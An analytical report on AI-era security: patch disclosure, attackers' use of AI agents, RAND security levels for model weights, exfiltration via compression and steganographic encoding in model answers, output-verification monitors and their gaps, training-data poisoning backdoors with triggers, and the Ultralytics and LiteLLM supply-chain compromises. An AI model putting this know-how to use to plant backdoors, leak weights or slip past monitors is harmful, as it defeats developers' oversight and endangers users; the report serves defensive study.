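A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves, *r* the chance that they build an attack from the published fix, and *u* the share of users who haven't installed the fix when that attack arrives. Publishing the fix reduces the expected number of exposed users if

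p > r × u

The examples below use 35% for *u*, borrowed from the Qualys figure for day 28. The other numbers are invented.

| Chance attackers find the flaw alone (*p*) | Chance they attack through the fix (*r*) | Exposed per 1,000 users, no fix | Exposed per 1,000 users, published fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 35 |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 210 |
| 50% | 60% | 500 | 210 |

The model underestimates the benefit of fixing flaws, because the share of users who haven't installed a fix shrinks over time, while an unfixed flaw stays available to attackers for years. AI raises both *p* and *r*, so it makes finding flaws first more valuable and publishing the fixes more dangerous.

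Nobody has measured *p* well. Anthropic's ledger gives a rough idea of how often AI finds the same flaw twice:

1,654 duplicates ÷ 7,349 entries = about 23%

These duplicates are repeat findings by Anthropic's own models. Attackers using different models and instructions would probably find fewer of the same flaws. The 23% is also a share of entries, not flaws, so one easy flaw that agents reported five times adds four duplicates. But Anthropic removes many duplicates before they reach the ledger, which makes the figure too low.

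The share of entries withdrawn (6% of the ledger) is a closer measure of independent rediscovery, because those entries include flaws that outsiders reported first, but Anthropic withdrew others for different reasons. Neither figure includes flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

Some people who handle vulnerability reports assume that rediscovery is common. One wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that they were tempted to treat every flaw found with an LLM as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop keeping such flaws secret while developers work on a fix. According to a reply archived by Openwall (2026), the maintainers of Linux and of several widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses, seem to agree. The duplicate reports these maintainers receive support their view, but their projects are popular and many people scan them with the same tools. A flaw in obscure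 software may stay hidden much longer.

### What a published fix tells attackers

According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026), Google argues that LLMs work especially well on flaws that developers have already fixed, because the model only has to read a limited set of sources, such as the old and new code, the release notes and any published research. To find an unknown flaw, it has to search much more widely.

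*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw. The probes may have been a response to the patch, but the timing could also be a coincidence, because automated scanners send similar probes to websites all the time. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. He says his agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch existed (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

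A patched flaw in the print management software PaperCut came under mass attack in August 2026, four days after it became public. Investigators cited by Google believe the attackers used an LLM to write and test the exploit and choose targets, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). These cases support Project Zero's decision to drop the extra time after a patch, but they are anecdotes and don't show how long attackers usually need.

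AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the PHP patches of 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

### What investigators have seen attackers do with AI

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so their evidence that attackers use AI is strong. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

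Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at detecting dangerous ones. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all attackers. It also leaves out people who use other companies' models or run open-weight ones on their own machines.

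The most serious case in the sample is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools, let it carry out many stages of the attack on its own, and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

Evidence is weaker when investigators find only what an attacker left behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a web administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published reasons are features of the script, such as textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These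 are good evidence that an AI model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google may have stopped the criminals before they could use the exploit.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google said it had seen such use. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an unprotected server. The system compares web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it with no human involved.

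The server also held data stolen from victims, which shows that its operator had attacked real organisations. Exploit_agent may not have carried out those attacks alone, because the server held other attack tools. A comment in the settings calls the system a "pilot". The comments are in Russian and many of the targets were French websites, but neither fact identifies the operator.

Other attackers use AI tools built for legitimate security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had been using one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations. Google finds that these tools are fast but conspicuous because they generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable code behind.

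It is harder to say how many successful attacks depended on AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. The increase could be an early effect of AI, but it covers only one month, and Google hasn't shown that AI caused it.

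### Who gains, now and later

A common forecast is that AI will favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run. The long-run argument is that developers can scan their code before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. Once developers remove a flaw, no attacker can use it. Results from curl fit this argument. After repeated AI searches, the latest scan found only low-severity vulnerabilities.

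But curl has capable maintainers who fix what the tools find, and many products don't. Old devices may never get an update, and new code brings new flaws. Software flaws are also only one of the ways attackers get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) traces 31% of breaches to them, so installing every patch would not have prevented most breaches. If flaws become scarce, attackers can put more effort into stealing passwords or deceiving staff.

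The argument for a difficult interim is that too few people are available to fix vulnerabilities. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports are multiplying while repairs are not speeding up. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but now do so faster and at greater scale. He recommends that defenders also use AI agents, a product Google sells.

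Garrity, by contrast, thinks that giving defenders advanced models currently helps them more than it helps attackers, and that companies have exaggerated the danger. His data support him up to June 2026, since early attacks hadn't increased even though far more flaws had become public. They don't cover the jump in zero-days in August or the autonomous attacks Google reported in November.

Users could plausibly be less safe for a while, because patching had already slowed before the new models arrived and attackers can now automate the reading of patches. How much safer users become in the long run depends on how many developers scan their code before release and how many users install updates automatically. Browsers such as Firefox do well on both counts, so if the forecast is right, zero-day attacks should fall there first.

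## Protecting model weights: security levels and technical controls

A developer can't cut off someone who runs a stolen copy of its model, so it has to prevent the theft. Most plans to do this use RAND's scale of five security levels.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, training is expensive, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but anyone who has the finished weights can run a model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Second, weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are large and few people need to read them in full.

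### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and searched for records of real attacks. They came up with 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Ways | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company hasn't patched |
| Stealing or misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
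| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access to information |
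| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The researchers normally included a method only if they found evidence that someone had used it. They made exceptions for secret methods that several experts had vouched for and for newer AI attacks that most experts thought likely. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

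RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The experts rated how feasible each attack method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating is an estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the method against an average technology company with only basic defences. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to steal them.

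These ratings are informed opinions. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks, so RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and what the strongest states can do, partly because governments keep most such operations secret.

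### What the five levels require

RAND used the ratings to assign defences to security levels. If a class of attacker had a realistic chance of using a method (a score above 1), RAND included the defence against that method at the matching level. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so the defences against them appear only at the top two levels.

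| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, regular updates, limited permissions, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
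| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware-encrypted computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

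Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 need but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state. RAND based the levels on interviews and workshops, not on attacks against systems built to each standard. A company that has every SL3 measure has therefore met the experts' expectations, but nobody has shown that those measures would keep out a crime syndicate.

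### The SL5 Standard and its long lead times

Current best practice at AI developers doesn't reach SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force is a non-profit project that brings together AI developers, chip makers, data centre operators and security officials. In March 2026 it published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what reaching SL5 would require.

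The draft has 43 controls in ten families, including 11 for networks and communications and nine for suppliers. It adapts them from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They can do this only if the parts that take longest to prepare are ready beforehand, so the draft concentrates on those and leaves many other necessary controls for later versions.

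Buildings are one of the parts that take a long time to complete. The draft borrows US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and builders have to include radio shielding because computers give off signals that a spy can read from a distance. Racks that process the most important models need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion.

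Adding security features to chips also takes years, because they have to be in the design before the chip is manufactured. Developers therefore have to tell chip makers what they need long before they place an order. To vet staff, a company must set up background checks, find people who can pass them and work out what each state's employment and privacy laws allow.

Nevo, RAND's lead author, doubts that companies can do all this alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argues that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a leading state. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

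### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

Every extra copy of the weights has to be defended, so at SL2 a company keeps the weights on a limited number of servers and off employees' laptops. At SL3, even authorised staff can't open the files directly. They work through a program that lets them run or adjust the model but makes the weights hard to copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also recommends such a narrow interface, with checks for attempts to extract the weights.

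The risk of insider theft grows with the number of people who can copy the weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or helping someone else do so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year is about 39% with 500 people and 2% with 20.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface eases the conflict by letting many people use the model without being able to copy it. But the interface may have flaws, and limiting access doesn't protect a copy that everyone has forgotten. A thief may also be able to imitate a model by sending it many questions through its public interface, without access to the weights.

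### Two-person approval and staff vetting

Under two-person approval, an employee can move the weights or change their protection only after a second authorised person agrees to the request. In a stronger version, each person holds part of a cryptographic key, so neither can unlock the weights alone. Two-person approval stops a rogue employee acting alone or a hacker with one stolen account. It fails if the two people work together, if the second approves requests without reading them, or if an intruder controls both their computers.

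Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out of these roles. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five tiers by how much harm the person could do. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. In the top two tiers, investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present.

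A private company can't check people as thoroughly as a government can, because the law limits which records it can use. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. A person who passes every check can still be open to bribery or blackmail a year later. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and they stress two-person approval partly for this reason.

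### Hardware-encrypted computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the server at that moment may be able to read them from memory. Hardware-encrypted computing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to close this gap:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip.
2. When the chip starts, it runs only software with a valid digital signature.
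3. The chip uses its key to prove to another machine what it is and which software it is running.
4. That machine then sends the encrypted weights and the means to unlock them.
5. The chip decrypts the weights internally, blocks the rest of the server from reading them and encrypts anything it sends out.

An intruder who takes over the server would then find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

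Technical controls for protecting model weights still had gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Commercial products also don't claim to withstand physical attacks on the chip. Even when software is signed, an intruder may be able to leak the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, but so far this is a research design.

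### How long it takes to copy the weights

A company can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the protected machines. Software on those machines cannot change the limit, which works even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 50 kilobytes a second:

2,000,000,000 kilobytes ÷ 50 kilobytes per second = 40,000,000 seconds, or about 463 days

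The limit applies to each site separately, so extra copies weaken it. If ten data centres hold the same weights, an intruder with access to all of them can take a different tenth from each and complete the theft in 46 days. The limit also does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

The main difficulty is that answers to customers have to leave through the same connection. At 50 kilobytes a second, 4.32 gigabytes can leave per day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes several types of average user, which we can use to estimate how many customers that amount would serve. The table assumes 6 bytes per word, 1 megabyte per image and 4 kilobytes per second of speech.

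| What each customer receives per day | Data per customer | Customers the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 144,000 |
| Ten pages and one image | About 1 megabyte | About 4,200 |
| Ten pages, one image and 30 minutes of speech | About 8.2 megabytes | About 525 |

A large AI service needs a far higher limit than this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) states that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. A limit of 400 gigabytes a day would be about 93 times higher than the one above, and an attacker could steal 2 terabytes of weights in five days.

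RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting the rate of outgoing data. Some considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work. Both views can be right, depending on the system. A limit is much better suited to a text model used by a small research team than to a public service that produces images and speech. The protected network in the SL5 draft has no public customers, and the draft doesn't yet specify a rate. It recommends saving capacity by, for example, removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers.

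### What compression does to the copying time

A thief can compress model weights before sending them out. Companies already compress models to cut running costs, commonly to half or a quarter of their original size. Brown and colleagues show that a thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work right away. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list, so the thief needs to send only the list and the position of each match. The thief then rebuilds an approximate model and repairs it with some extra training.

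The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They compressed it from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which the paper calls 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold. After the repair, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was only 1.6% lower than before compression. The repair used about 0.01% as much data as the original training. Applying the same repair training to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the thief does need the stolen file.

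Brown and colleagues also model the risk of getting caught. If the company has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day, then

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

With a 1% daily chance of detection, compression greatly changes the outcome for the 2-terabyte model:

| Compression | Copying time at 50 kilobytes a second | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
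| None | 463 days | 1% |
| 4-fold | 116 days | 31% |
| 16-fold | 29 days | 75% |
| 100-fold | 4.6 days | 95% |

The last row is the least certain. The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more comes mainly from a larger model, Llama-3-70B, and shows only that the compressed weights stay numerically close to the originals, not what a restored model could do. Even the 16-fold result comes from a model far smaller than the ones a state would want to steal, and a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether a restored model could still find software flaws. A thief would also gain less from compression if the company's 2-terabyte file is already compressed. Still, a company that bases its limit on the full size of its weights probably overestimates how long a theft would take.

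Brown and colleagues also tried several defences, such as making weights harder to compress. They favour forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that help investigators trace a stolen copy. These watermarks are cheap and fairly hard to remove, but they help only after a theft.

### Checking the answers that leave

A company that can't tightly limit its traffic can instead check whether the traffic is genuine. An intruder who controls a server could hide the weights in ordinary answers, for instance by writing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or strange wording, which a careful thief can avoid.

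Rinberg and colleagues check a language model's answers on a separate, trusted machine. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model calculates the probability of every option and then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted machine with the same model and seed should make the same choices. An answer that differs too much is suspicious. The trusted machine can check a finished answer much faster than the first machine wrote it, because it processes all the tokens at once.

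Tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes lead to a different word, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can hide a little data among them. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could be hidden this way with four open models. With the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could carry stolen data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives a false-alarm rate of below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its main text, a difference that would matter to a company handling millions of answers.

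A thief who first compressed the weights 16-fold would cut the 200 days to about 13. The method also guards against only one route of theft. It doesn't cover stolen backups, and it wouldn't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted machine would produce the same output. One author works at Anthropic, which has an obvious use for the method, but the paper doesn't test it on a commercial service.

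The work on compression and on checking answers provides measurements, but only from open models in a laboratory. Support for most of the other controls comes from expert judgement and experience with other kinds of secrets. Nevo proposes testing the controls more directly by having US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee accounts.

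### Isolated networks

In the SL5 draft, the whole network for developing the most sensitive models has no connection to the internet. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can use the weights directly. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. If staff need to move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows, they have to carry it on an encrypted drive. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

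An outside hacker can't log in directly to an isolated network, but the software, equipment and training data that people have to bring in can each carry an attack. RAND includes reaching isolated networks in its list of 38 attack methods and names Iran's nuclear programme as one of the heavily protected targets that suffered severe breaches. The draft requires staff to hold and screen all incoming data before it enters the network. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening can't reliably catch data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt an AI model.

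### Why secret methods are harder to guard

A developer's training methods are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learned a developer's methods could skip years of work.

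Most of the controls above rely on weights being large files in known places, so they do less to protect training methods. A ten-page description of a new method takes up about 30 kilobytes, which would pass through the 50-kilobyte limit in under a second. An employee can also remember the idea and mention it at a conference. Researchers keep methods in code, documents, messages and memory, so securing any one location would not protect them.

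Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such methods and define five security levels that match those for weights. They mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge, so that each person knows only what their work requires and few people know a whole method. The two lowest levels consist mostly of good security habits that many developers may already have. The third adds formal rules for labelling secrets, separate networks and a programme to detect insiders. The top two could include shielded workplaces, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Like the levels for weights, these are based on expert opinion, and the report doesn't specify which methods are worth the effort of protecting.

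### Whether any company can resist a determined state

The strongest attackers on RAND's scale have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, along with spies, hacking tools and legal powers that a state has built up over decades. To earn money from a model, a company has to keep the weights in use, so some machines and people must always have access to them. Sceptics conclude that attackers this strong will eventually get in, and that even eight layers of defence would only create false confidence.

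Supporters can accept much of this and still defend the spending. States carry out only a handful of top-priority operations, and measures that fail against those can still stop criminals, disgruntled employees and routine state hacking. Delaying a thief also helps because models become outdated quickly. OpenAI's Astra surpassed Mythos Preview's published exploit results within about five months, so a thief who needed 463 days would end up with an outdated model. Someone could still use an old model to do harm, especially to people who haven't patched the flaws it can find.

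The argument about cost is weaker because, as RAND points out, a leading state has already paid for its hackers and tools and can reuse them, so one more theft may cost it little. Better security deters a state most when an attack would risk something scarce, such as a spy inside the company or an unknown software flaw that the state could have used elsewhere.

### The price in research speed

Much of the resistance to the top levels comes from researchers' need to work quickly. In an SL5 weight enclave, the company would have to test and sign any code before researchers could run it on the model. The draft allows faster experiments outside the enclaves, but not with direct access to the weights. The draft may also make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because the machines would have to exchange far more data than the limit allows. One speculative workaround is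 to carry updates between buildings on drives once a day.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most damage productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of the cost varied widely. Nevo adds that a company bears the full burden of preventing a theft but only part of the harm from one, and that it falls behind if its competitors don't slow down too. He and the SL5 Task Force therefore want developers to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting now and put off the most disruptive rules until a model needs them. This limits the early disruption to research, but it relies on developers recognising when the rules are needed and being willing to slow down. The task force thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

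## Protecting training data, software packages and public interfaces

An attacker can damage an AI system, or copy much of what makes it valuable, without access to its weight files. Developers train models on text that strangers wrote, run software that other people maintain, and sell answers to anyone with an account. Their business depends on all three, so they can't simply shut outsiders out.

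### Poisoned documents in the training data

Data poisoning means planting text that teaches a model something harmful. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with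 up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the poison. For a 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned share was tiny:

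250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of 260 billion

At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly mild harm, because they could measure it during training. They also taught a model to switch from English to German. In a more worrying test, they used fine-tuning, which is later training on selected examples, to teach a version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

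Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in web text survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier results as inconclusive. One 2024 study found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish could survive, but it only tested models with up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors last better in large models, but its authors had not planted them in the initial training data. In Souly and colleagues' own experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

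Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex backdoors, such as ones that make a model write insecure code. The study is strong evidence that simple backdoors need few documents, but much weaker evidence that someone could put a dangerous backdoor into a finished commercial model.

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where a piece of training data came from and what it contained. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 study, showed that some large datasets were only lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy an expired site and change what later users of the list downloaded. If the list also records a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, the developer can reject anything that has changed, but this also discards items that changed for harmless reasons.

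Fingerprints don't help if the text was already malicious when someone fingerprinted it. The same 2023 study estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of the 13-billion-weight models' data that 250 documents made up.

Better records of where training data came from help a developer who discovers poisoned data to find and remove everything else from the same source. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, argues for such records on the ground that nobody can filter out poisoned data later. That claim is too strong, since training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors.

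Developers can also filter their data before training. Random tokens are easy to spot, but fluent text with a hidden purpose isn't. Suppose a filter has to leave no more than 100 poisoned documents, the number that failed in the experiment:

required detection rate = 1 − (100 ÷ documents planted)

To let through no more than 100 poisoned documents, the filter must catch 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000, and an attacker can easily write more. False alarms do less harm here than in a search for software flaws. If the filter wrongly removes 0.1% of 200 million clean documents, the developer loses 200,000, which it can probably spare.

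Some poisoned training data may contain nothing obviously harmful. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models learned to give chosen responses that never appeared in their training data. A filter for those responses would not detect the poison.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and tests the finished model. This is plausible, but it only helps developers who carry out those checks. The 250-document study didn't test any filters or tools for detecting backdoors.

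### The Ultralytics compromise

AI developers build much of their software from ready-made packages, many of them from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A malicious package runs with the same access as the program that uses it, so it might be able to reach training data or passwords.

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used package for recognising objects in images. The first two came through GitHub Actions, the service that built the project's releases. The service stores files from one build and reuses them in the next. The attacker tampered with these stored files, so the project's own build put malicious code into those releases.

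According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version was available for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. Two days later, the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI. Gooding (2024) explains in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that the project had failed to replace upload tokens (passwords for publishing software) that the attacker had stolen earlier.

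The malicious code mined cryptocurrency, which made it easy to notice. One user reported that the package was using all of a processor's capacity. Others saw that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. An attacker who wanted to steal training data would probably have tried to use less computing power.

### LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner

A more serious attack in March 2026 involved LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to hundreds of language models. Machines running it often hold keys to several AI services. LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*.

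The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got in through a security tool. They had compromised Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its automatic build, and used it to steal a maintainer's password for PyPI. The main events on 24 March, from NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* and the security company Integrity360, took three hours:

- 10:39 UTC: the attackers publish the first malicious version.
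- 10:52: they publish a second version. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, notes that installing this one was enough to trigger the theft of passwords and keys, even if no program used the package.
- 11:48: researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the attack because a bug in the malicious code keeps starting new copies of it and crashes their system.
- 12:44: the attackers flood the public warning with spam and use maintainers' stolen accounts to close it.
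- 13:38: PyPI blocks all downloads of LiteLLM.

At the usual rate, programs would have downloaded LiteLLM about 420,000 times in those three hours. The number of victims is probably much lower, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions. But attackers could use each stolen key to break into another system, as the break-in at Trivy had led to the one at LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to malicious versions of another package, telnyx, that appeared three days later.

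FutureSearch found the attack about an hour after the second version came out, but finding it might have taken much longer if the malicious code had not contained a bug.

### What signatures and build records can catch

A signed release carries a digital signature made with a secret key. The signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious code too.

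Build provenance adds a signed statement from the service that built the package. The statement, which PyPI calls an attestation, identifies the project and the build process. A user's installation software could refuse any new version that lacks the expected statement. This would have worked for some of the malicious versions:

| Malicious versions | How they reached PyPI | Would a provenance check flag them? |
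|---|---|---|
| First two of Ultralytics | The project's own build, after tampering | No, because the project's real build produced them |
| Last two of Ultralytics | Direct upload with a stolen token | Yes, because the statement from the build would be missing |
| Both of LiteLLM | Upload with stolen publishing access | Yes, if users expected a statement from the project's own build |

Ultralytics claimed the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, calls this unfounded. A provenance statement can be accurate even when the build it describes has been compromised. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that attestations helped people audit the attack, which is good evidence that they help investigators, but they didn't stop the malicious versions from reaching users.

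Comparing a package with its public source code can also reveal malicious code. Users noticed the first malicious Ultralytics version this way. The malicious code in LiteLLM was also missing from the project's GitHub repository, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. A company can automate this check by rebuilding the package from the source and looking for differences from the published version. The check misses malicious code that the attacker has also added to the source.

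Waiting a day before installing each new version would have protected a company from the LiteLLM attack and from the malicious Ultralytics versions for which Snyk gives removal times. Waiting works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime.

### Model files that can run code

Developers also download trained models, and opening a model file can be as risky as running a program. For years, researchers shared models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. These instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code as soon as someone opens it. Scanners can look for suspicious instructions, but attackers can disguise them.

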